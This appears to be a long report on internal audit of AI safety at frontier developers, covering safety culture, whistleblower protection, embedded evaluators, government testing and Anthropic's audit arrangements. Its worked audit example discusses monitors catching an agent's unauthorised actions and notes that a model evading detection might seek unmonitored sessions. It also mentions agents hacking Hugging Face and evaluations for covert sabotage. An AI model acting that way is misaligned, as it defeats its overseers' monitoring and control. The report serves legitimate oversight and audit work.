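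California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives safety staff some protection. It requires large frontier developers to let them report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company, to update the person who made the report every month, and to share such reports with directors at least once a quarter. It also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues with authority to investigate.

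That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general. The act also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer in another department who notices a missing safeguard might not be covered. A developer could extend the same protection to all staff in its own policy and name internal audit as one place to take concerns. Internal audit should not be the only one, because an employee who distrusts the company needs to be able to reach a public authority without asking the company first.

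## Auditing safety culture

A developer can forbid retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns and still hear very few. If engineers have watched a colleague delay a launch and then miss a promotion, they will probably keep quiet despite the policy. Auditors who find a broken control need to know about such pressures, because a repaired control may soon break again if everyone still expects launches to come first.

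### Values, attitudes and behaviour

The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) defines culture as the choices employees make in doing their jobs and working with others, and whatever drives those choices, such as bonuses, targets and shared beliefs. Organisational behaviour is the observable part of culture. Safety culture is the part that affects how people deal with danger, especially when safety conflicts with speed or cost.

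Researchers measure safety climate, a narrower concept, more often than safety culture. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) defines safety climate as employees' perceptions of an organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) defines it as the degree to which employees believe that safety is truly a priority.

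Suppose a developer promises on its website that safety comes before launch dates. In a staff survey, 85% agree that managers take safety seriously. Yet project records show that managers shortened safety testing before six of the last eight launches. The promise is a stated value, the survey result is a reported attitude, and the shortened testing is observed behaviour. The staff may have answered sincerely, because most never see the test schedule. An auditor who relied only on the website and the survey would mislead the board.

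### Can auditors judge a culture?

An audit compares what happened with a criterion, and a criterion for good culture is hard to define. If auditors told the board that a research team was "too relaxed about risk", the head of research could reply that this was a matter of taste. The IIA's *Report on the Development and Public Consultation Processes* (2025) acknowledges that no frameworks for organisational behaviour currently exist.

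The IIA approaches culture by auditing behaviour. Its *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* was published on 15 December 2025 and takes effect a year later. It sets a mandatory minimum for assurance work on organisational behaviour, with four requirements on governance, four on risk management and seven on controls. For example, auditors assess whether the board oversees behaviour, whether someone tracks gaps between expected and actual behaviour until they close, and whether bonuses fit the organisation's objectives.

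Under the Topical Requirement, the chief audit executive still chooses audit subjects by risk, so culture need not be audited every year. But if behaviour turns out to matter in another audit, the auditors must consider whether the requirements apply. For example, they would have to do so in an audit of the sign-off rule for new models if engineers said they had skipped the signature to meet a deadline. Auditors can leave out any requirement if they record why, so a developer's claim to follow the Topical Requirement would not prove that its auditors had covered all fifteen requirements.

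The IIA received 405 survey responses to its draft. Common concerns included its scope, the burden on small audit teams and the training auditors would need. The IIA replied that auditors do not have to be experts in organisational behaviour, and the user guide allows them to hire outside help.

The Topical Requirement mostly measures behaviour against the organisation's own objectives, which is a bigger difficulty for AI developers. If a company's main objective is to release the best model first, an engineer who skips a safety test may be acting in line with it. The auditors should therefore take their criteria from the safety framework, the law and the board's decisions. For example, they can check whether a launch met the criterion "The evaluation team completes every planned test before release".

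Some important parts of culture, such as whether junior staff feel free to disagree, have no obvious pass mark. Auditors can tell the board what they heard about these but should not give assurance on them.

### Methods for auditing behaviour

Bank supervisors have some experience assessing culture. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, describes its approach in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015). Its examiners, some of them psychologists, read documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings to watch how directors make decisions. Wells Fargo's internal auditors never assessed whether the bank's sales goals were reasonable. The IIA's user guide now includes a sample audit of incentives, which looks for rewards that could lead staff to take shortcuts or keep problems to themselves.

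Anonymous surveys reach the most people. Auditors can check the answers against records if the questions ask about specific events, such as "Did you drop a safety test in the past three months to meet a deadline?", rather than opinions, such as "Do managers value safety?" People in a team of four may doubt that a survey is anonymous, so auditors could report results only for groups of ten or more. They should also report how many people did not answer. If 60 of 100 researchers respond and nine say they dropped a test, the share among all 100 could be from 9% to 49%.

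In structured interviews, auditors ask everyone the same questions. They might ask each person to describe the last launch step by step and the last time they disagreed with a decision. Junior staff will speak more freely without their managers in the room. People who have recently left have less to fear, although some may have a grudge.

Looking for root causes can connect findings that seem unrelated. Suppose three audits in one year found a late signature, a skipped retest and an incident report filed two weeks late, and management fixed each problem separately. If all three happened because the company had announced launch dates before testing began, the board needs to know about the launch dates. Auditors who expect to find a cultural cause tend to find one, so a second auditor should classify the causes without seeing the first auditor's answers.

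Records of behaviour, such as test schedules and approval emails, depend least on what people are willing to tell an auditor. But they rarely show why someone acted as they did, and they leave out decisions made in informal conversations.

### Do safety-climate scores predict accidents?

Occupational researchers have tested whether workplaces with better climate scores have fewer accidents. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if higher scores go perfectly with fewer accidents. Meta-analyses by Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (*Workplace Safety*, 2009), Beus and colleagues, and Clarke (2006) each combined many such studies. Beus and colleagues cite Clarke's results.

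| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | −0.33 |
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's climate and its accidents, mostly without a forward-looking design | −0.39 |
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of the climate and their accidents | −0.14 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 |
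| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate and its earlier injuries | −0.29 |

The order of events matters because an accident can lower people's opinion of safety at work. If researchers survey staff in June and count injuries from the previous year, their results may partly measure this reaction. Clarke found a stronger relationship between safety climate and accidents in studies where staff were surveyed before accidents were counted, but she combined scores for individuals and groups. Beus and colleagues separated them and found that, for groups, past injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries.

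The correlation of −0.24 is therefore the most relevant figure for an auditor who wants a warning. Suppose 100 teams are split evenly between good and poor climates, and evenly between many and few later injuries. At that correlation, 31 of the 50 teams with a poor climate would have many injuries, compared with 19 of the 50 with a good one. The climate score can justify a closer look at a team that scores poorly, but it is far too weak a predictor to clear a team that scores well.

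Even this figure is uncertain, because it comes from only 11 samples with 448 groups in total, and the results varied so much that the true correlation could be zero in some settings. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. An AI developer that reorganises its teams every few months should not rely on last year's survey. A correlation between climate and later injuries also doesn't prove that a better climate prevents them. *Enhancing hospital safety* found a strong link between climate and safety performance but called for more research on causality.

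The research offers some practical advice for designing a survey. Team averages are more informative than individual answers. Perceived management commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30, so auditors should ask what managers do when safety and deadlines conflict. They should also keep questions about danger separate from questions about culture. Beus and colleagues point out that some jobs, such as firefighting, are risky however good the safety climate is. Likewise, a researcher may think a new model is very dangerous but that the company is handling it well.

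Accident counts can also be misleading. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. Staff at a developer with no reported incidents may be hiding them, and a rise in reports can mean that staff have become less afraid to report.

These studies mostly cover workplaces such as factories, oil platforms and hospitals, where injuries are common enough to count and workers get hurt. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, and no developer has a history of catastrophes to compare with its survey results. Climate scores might help predict smaller failures, such as a test environment left connected to the internet, but nobody has shown this.

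### A sample engagement at an AI developer

An audit committee might ask whether, over the past year, staff gave safety the priority that the safety framework promises. To answer, the auditors could combine a short survey and some interviews with four measures of behaviour.

| Measure | What it would miss | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| How often managers cut evaluation time before a launch | Plans that were too short from the start | Plan less time, so that nobody has to cut it |
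| How long safety concerns stayed open | Concerns that nobody dared to raise | Close concerns without resolving them |
| Who overruled safety staff, and for what recorded reason | Objections that staff dropped under pressure | Talk staff out of an objection before they write it down |
| Whether bonuses reward or punish a delay for safety | Company shares, praise and promotions | Add a safety target that everyone meets |

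To check whether evaluation time was cut, the auditors would compare the first approved test plan for each launch with the testing that was done. Suppose the plan gave the evaluation team 20 days and the team got 11. If the team ran every test and finished early because of better software, the shorter time did no harm. If it gave the model only one attempt at each task when the plan called for ten, the results may be misleading. The auditors would also compare the plan with those for earlier models, to catch a manager who had allowed only 11 days from the start.

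The auditors should be careful with averages when they measure how long staff concerns stay open, because an average for closed concerns leaves out those still open. If managers closed six of ten concerns within ten days and the other four have been open for more than two months, that average would look excellent. The board should also see the age of each open concern and how many were open when a model launched. To catch false closures, the auditors can ask the people who raised the concerns whether they consider them resolved.

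An executive who overrules safety staff twice a year and explains why may be doing the job properly, and a year in which no one overrules them may mean that they have given up objecting. The auditors should therefore also look for objections that changed a decision. For each overruled objection, they would check whether the executive had the authority to overrule it, gave a reason before the launch and answered the objection. A competitor's upcoming launch may explain the decision, but it does not answer an objection that a test was invalid. Safety staff should record their recommendation before they meet the launch team, so that the auditors can see whether it changed.

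Bonuses are easier to examine because the rules are usually in writing. Suppose a manager can earn $40,000 for launching on time and $5,000 for meeting safety goals. Delaying the launch for an extra test would cost the manager $40,000, while skipping the test would risk at most $5,000. The company could move the target date whenever a safety problem justifies it, so the manager loses nothing by waiting. Paying people for every delay would encourage pointless ones. The auditors should also check what happened to people who delayed a launch, although there may be too few of them to show a pattern.

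The auditors should report these results separately rather than combine them into a culture score. A director can do little with a score of 72 out of 100, and managers would soon learn how to raise it. If the auditors report that managers cut testing before six of eight launches and recorded a reason for only two, the board can ask about the other four.

### What is known about culture at AI developers

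Frontier developers do not appear to publish regular surveys of their staff's views on safety culture. Outsiders learn about that culture mostly from journalists, open letters and former employees.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both could be true, and an auditor could check by comparing the planned tests with the completed ones.

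If a newspaper reports that many employees at a developer do not believe the company can safely release its strongest model, the report is important evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the company's safety culture. Employees may voice such doubts openly because the company listens to them, or they may have gone to a journalist because it does not listen.

Open letters have a similar limitation. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff criticise them openly. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. This suggests they feared the consequences of signing, but 13 signatories are too few to show how common that fear was.

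People who speak out are unrepresentative of staff. Some have a grievance, and former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones. Satisfied staff have little reason to call a journalist, while worried staff have reason to stay quiet if they own valuable shares or, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, fear for their jobs. Public evidence could therefore make a company's culture look worse or better than it is. If 20 of a company's 4,000 employees express doubts to a reporter, the share of all staff who agree with them could be 5% or 60%.

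Internal auditors could ask all 4,000 the same questions. They could also ask those with doubts whether they had told anyone inside the company, then check the records to see what happened next.

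## Working with external auditors, embedded evaluators and governments

Internal auditors would be one of several groups checking a frontier developer's safety work. By late 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and had agreed to do so at OpenAI, and governments were testing some models before release. A board that gets favourable reports from several of these groups can easily assume that all of the safety work has been checked, even if some parts have not.

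### Coordination and reliance

Standard 9.5 of the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers, inside and outside the company, and to consider relying on their work in place of the internal audit function's own tests. A chief audit executive who relies on another provider's work must document the reasons and remains responsible for the function's conclusions. If coordination fails, they must raise the problem with senior management and, if necessary, with the board.

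Under combined assurance, all the assurance providers plan their work together and report on it jointly to the board. They usually start with an assurance map, a table with the company's risks down the side and the providers across the top. At an AI developer, the map might show that three groups test the misuse classifiers and nobody checks who can access the backup copies of the model weights.

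External financial auditors can save time by using tests that internal auditors have already done, and detailed rules govern when they may do so. Under International Standard on Auditing 610, they must first decide whether the internal auditors are competent, whether their position in the company supports their objectivity, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control. All three conditions are necessary, so even highly competent internal auditors would not qualify if they answered to the finance chief. The external auditors must also repeat some of the internal auditors' work, and do more of the work themselves where the risk is high or the conclusion depends on judgement.

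If an outside evaluator reports that a model almost never deceives its users, the AI developer's internal auditors could ask whether the evaluator's staff had built such tests before, who paid them, and whether the evaluator kept the raw transcripts. The auditors could then rescore some of the transcripts before using the result.

### How three checks can be worth one

Suppose three providers would each have a 60% chance of finding a serious fault in a safeguard if they examined it. If all three examine it independently, the chance that at least one finds the fault is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). But if each examines it only half the time, assuming that the others probably have, each has a 30% chance of finding the fault and together they have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). That is only slightly better than one provider who always examines it, but a board that counts three providers may still think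 the chance is 94%.

The providers can also repeat each other's claims without checking them. A research lead might tell an outside evaluator that staff read every alert from the system that monitors AI agents. The evaluator lists this in a report as an assumption, the internal auditors cite the report, and management tells the board that two independent groups have looked at monitoring, although neither group has checked any alerts.

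Outside evaluators can help prevent this by listing the claims they took on trust. Internal auditors with access to the records could then test each one.

### Reviews by outside organisations

A third-party compliance review is an outside organisation's assessment of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but acknowledge the cost, security risk and possible damage to the company's reputation. For each practical question, such as who does the review and how much the company publishes, they offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. Their method for turning promises into testable controls also suits internal audit.

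*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company, including its security and internal use of models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels could be useful to a board because "independently audited" alone could mean anything from two weeks of reading documents to a year of unrestricted testing.

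METR has the longest public record of reviewing a developer's own case for safety. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised that report during the review, and METR assessed both versions.

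In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company's report does not adequately support this claim. The risk might still be very low, but Anthropic's directors would have had good reason to ask for a better argument. Because the review was public, they could read METR's objections without going through an executive.

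A review of one company's report covers only the risks that the company chose to write about. METR chose the subject of its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. Internal auditors should include a similar statement in reports that leave out confidential evidence.

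### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which an evaluator cannot see by testing the model alone. Apollo Research would benefit from more embedded evaluation, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

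In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first on 18 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named two more on 15 October, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The company was also in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

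Their terms differ a good deal. The table includes details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes several of the agreements.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks from the company's models | Six staff on site, with internal tools | Will publish results, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
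| Accenture at Anthropic | Attack models, assess their alignment and test safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information at OpenAI's request |
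| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Terms cover this one run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
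| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Its own analysis platform, applied to OpenAI's models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Goodfire's role is closer to the second line than to an audit, because it helps the company's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The work may well be valuable, but directors should not count it as independent assurance.

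The evaluators' funding also differs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce is also working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, funds Accenture's work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

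Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. An internal auditor deciding whether to rely on Accenture's findings should take both relationships into account, because a harsh report could upset Anthropic, which is Accenture's supplier and also pays its fees.

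OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

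OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot. But an employee with a serious concern may not wait for the company's permission to raise it, so a rule requiring permission is poorly suited to uncovering what managers would rather hide.

### Who decides what the public learns

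Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both companies, so such a ban would have to apply to individuals rather than organisations.

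Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that, in reply, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the terms that emerged in the following weeks were consistent with its account. Two days after the story, Anthropic announced METR's access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. These reports are compatible, since a company can redact the evidence for a conclusion without blocking the conclusion itself.

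Some redactions are necessary. A report that explained exactly how to get past a bioweapon filter would do more harm than good. But facts about how a company trains a model may be both trade secrets and essential to judging the model's risk, and the company has an interest in calling them secret.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce include some safeguards against the misuse of redactions. OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and both organisations can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Internal auditors could compare the full report with the public one and tell the committee whether each deletion protected confidential information or shielded an executive from criticism.

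Internal auditors could help with another restriction. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, and OpenAI declines to confirm this, internal auditors can check the logs. They could not publish the answer either, but they would report it to the board.

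### The White House accord and government evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have controls on their models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems, and an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure that the company acts.

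The accord comes close to describing an internal audit function, because its internal team has the right job and reports to the right people. However, Mascellino's summary mentions no requirement that this team be independent of management. A developer could give the work to a compliance team under the head of research and still claim to have the second layer. The board would then get its internal assurance from people whose boss runs the controls.

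The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly.

Government evaluators have the advantage that the companies they test do not fund them. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran separate tests of its biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safeguards, then published their methods and findings in a joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Government evaluators may also know things about foreign hackers or weapons programmes that they cannot share with private evaluators.

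But governments have interests of their own. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a senior US official called this the normal policy for every new frontier model. An internal auditor who had planned to rely on the British tests of Claude Opus 5.5 would have had to replace them at short notice or tell the board about the gap.

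The American evaluator is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reports that a White House office had asked some CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Internal auditors would recognise this problem, because an evaluator's formal position offers little protection if its staff answer to someone else in practice. Outsiders also struggle to judge how the US government tests models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

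### Could embedded evaluators replace internal auditors?

If METR already has six people at Anthropic, the company might ask why it also needs an internal audit function for safety. The table compares typical arrangements, and its column for internal auditors assumes a good charter and a supportive board.

| | Internal auditors | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unrestricted in principle, across the whole company | Often deep, but only within an agreed scope |
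| Loyalty | To the board, although the company employs them | To their own organisation, although they want the company to invite them back |
| Continuity | Permanent, so they can return to check repairs | Six weeks or four months in OpenAI's first phase |
| Publication | Normally none | Public reports, with some redactions |
| Power to compel a response | The board can order management to answer and act | Can escalate a dispute or publish, but cannot order anything |

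The best argument for relying on embedded evaluators alone is that they have the rarest skills. A developer would struggle to hire even two former evaluation researchers as internal auditors, while METR and Apollo Research have whole teams of them. Evaluators can also warn the public, which internal auditors normally cannot. Adding internal auditors would also take more of safety staff's time, since they would have to explain the same monitoring system twice.

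An evaluator who can judge a model's behaviour may have no mandate to examine the rest of the company. The tasks OpenAI announced do not cover bonuses, staff complaints or what executives tell the board. The company also controls how much the evaluators see. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An internal auditor whose charter promises unrestricted access can report a refusal to the audit committee as a breach of the charter.

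Transluce's evaluators also have only six weeks, from early December to January. If they found a serious flaw in the company's alignment tests and management promised to fix it by April, the evaluators would have left before they could check the repair. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

Most of these objections would disappear if embedded evaluators had permanent access to everything, a direct line to the board and a duty to follow up. A supporter of embedded evaluation could therefore reply that the faults lie in the first contracts. But with those changes, the company would still have an internal audit function, which would be outsourced and have the right to publish.

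A small developer might sensibly begin with the evaluators, because they can start within weeks and an internal audit function takes much longer to build. At a large developer, internal auditors and evaluators should do different work. Internal auditors would probably run METR's experiments less well than METR does. They would be more useful testing the facts that METR had to assume, examining areas outside its scope and checking fixes after it has left.

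The evaluators need more help from internal auditors than their critics tend to notice. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Internal auditors can check, long before the evaluators arrive, whether the company keeps the records needed to repeat a test.

### Dividing one audit among three providers

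Suppose a developer's safety framework sets conditions for letting a model with dangerous hacking skills work as an agent inside the company. A monitor must catch at least 90% of the agent's unauthorised actions, staff must examine every alert within a day, and the weights must be safe from foreign intelligence services. An executive must see evidence on each condition before approving the model.

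The chief audit executive meets the embedded evaluators and a government evaluator, and they divide the work as follows:

| Question | Who tests it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor recognise unauthorised actions? | Embedded evaluators | Plant 200 harmless attempts and count the alerts |
| Does the monitor run on every session? | Internal auditors | Compare the server's list of sessions with the monitor's |
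| Do staff examine alerts within a day? | Internal auditors | Check a random sample of alerts |
| Could a foreign intelligence service steal the weights? | Government evaluator | Simulate a theft with methods it knows such services use |
| Did the executive see the results before approving the model? | Internal auditors | Compare the approval with the original reports |

The monitor catches 184 of the 200 planted attempts, or 92%. This is encouraging but does not show that the true rate is above 90%, because a monitor with a true rate of exactly 90% would do at least this well about one time in five. To show that the true rate is above 90% with 95% confidence, the evaluators would need about 600 attempts at the same 92% catch rate. The internal auditors find that the server recorded 250,000 sessions but the monitor covered only 200,000, or 80%. If unauthorised actions are equally common in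 all sessions, the company would catch about 74% of them (0.92 × 0.80), below the 90% that the framework requires.

Neither group could have found this alone, because the evaluators had planted their attempts in sessions where the monitor was running, and the auditors could not have judged how well it worked. The true figure could be much lower than 74%, since a model trying to avoid detection might look for sessions without a monitor.

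Before using the 92%, the auditors check that the evaluators tested the version of the monitor the company runs, and that its engineers did not know which attempts to expect. They also replay 20 of the 200 attempts themselves. They cannot check the government's work this way. Its evaluator's methods are secret, so it reports only that it has "no current objection" to the security of the weights. The auditors pass this on but tell the board that they have not seen the evidence and are not giving assurance on it.

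When the group draws up its assurance map, it finds that nobody is testing a copy of the model that runs on a cloud partner's servers. The evaluators' agreement covers only the developer's own systems, the government evaluator assumed the partner was responsible, and the internal auditors have no right to enter the partner's premises. The audit committee asks management to negotiate that right and forbids using the agent on those servers until someone has checked them.

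Management promises to extend the monitor to every session by May. The evaluators leave in March, so the internal auditors return in June to compare the two lists of sessions again. They should also bring the evaluators back to write new attempts, because by then the engineers may have adjusted the monitor to catch the old ones.

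## Which AI developers have internal audit of safety

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both hiring internal auditors. Most of the advertised work concerns financial reporting, computer systems and legal compliance. The advertisements do not show that an auditor at either company has tested a safety framework.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

A company that claims to have internal audit of safety could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

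| Claim | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company has an internal audit function | A charter approved by the board | An advertisement for auditors |
| The function's remit covers AI safety | An audit plan that lists dangerous-capability evaluations or the safety framework | A mention of "AI risk" |
| It has completed safety engagements | An audit report, or the audit committee's account of one | A plan to do one |
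| Its findings changed something | A repaired control that the auditors tested again | Management's statement that it accepted the findings |

Companies seldom publish internal audit reports, so outsiders will usually find no information on the last two claims even if both are true. Suppose half of all developers have audited their safety work, and one in ten of those disclosed it. A developer that disclosed no audit would still have a 47% chance of having done one (0.45 / 0.95).

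Silence is more informative about the first claim. If 95% of listed companies with an internal audit function mention it in their filings, and we again start from a 50% chance that a listed company has one, that chance falls to about 5% when its filings mention none.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has an internal audit function. *Head of IT SOX*, an Anthropic job advertisement online in April 2026, describes a post under the company's Head of Internal Audit. The person hired will report on compliance to the board and its audit committee. *Head of Business Controls*, another Anthropic advertisement, which a jobs site carried in September, describes a second post under the same head.

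SOX is short for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Section 404 of the act requires a listed company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and both posts are about meeting this requirement.

Neither advertisement mentions model safety. The April post covers controls over who can use and change important computer systems, and the same skills would be useful for auditing the security of model weights. But an auditor checking who can alter the revenue figures has no reason to check who can copy a model. Two advertisements do not describe everything an audit team does, so other staff might already be examining safety.

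Both jobs combine designing controls with testing them. Companies often accept this while they prepare for a share sale, because somebody has to build the controls quickly. The same arrangement would work poorly for safety, because the auditors would be checking their own work.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. The advertisements mention the board and the audit committee, but not this one. If the auditors took on safety work, their charter should let them report to both committees. Otherwise, a finding about a dangerous model could go first to the audit committee, whose directors spend most of their time on the accounts.

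Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, assigns no task to internal audit in its governance section. The company promises to review its own implementation of the policy regularly but does not specify who will do so. An outside organisation is to check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, and the board gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations.

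A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, settles how to interpret the policy and handles reports that someone has broken it. This is a management job, so the officer could not give the board independent assurance about the result. The policy partly accounts for this problem by requiring that at least one director receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

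Internal auditors may still have a role in safety that the policy does not mention. Anthropic covers some legal requirements, including California's, in separate documents, and an internal audit charter could also assign safety work.

#### A self-review that changed the rules

The nearest thing to an audit result at Anthropic dates from October 2024, when Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It had found four shortfalls:

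| Shortfall | What the company did |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Clarified the policy |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
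| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin | Noted in the new policy that current techniques could not reliably measure such a margin |

This is good evidence that checking a company against its own safety framework can reveal real problems and lead to changes. But the company did not identify the reviewers as internal auditors or describe them as independent of the people who ran the tests, so this does not show that it has internal audit.

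The third shortfall was probably the most serious, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. An independent auditor might have agreed, but would first have wanted to repeat some of the tests with better techniques.

Three of the four remedies changed or clarified the policy, and there was a case for each. The company argued, for example, that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. But a team that misses a deadline by three days and then gets twice as long has an interest in the new rule. The board would have had more reason to trust the change if someone outside that team had first checked whether better scheduling would have been enough.

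#### A threshold that Anthropic has and has not met

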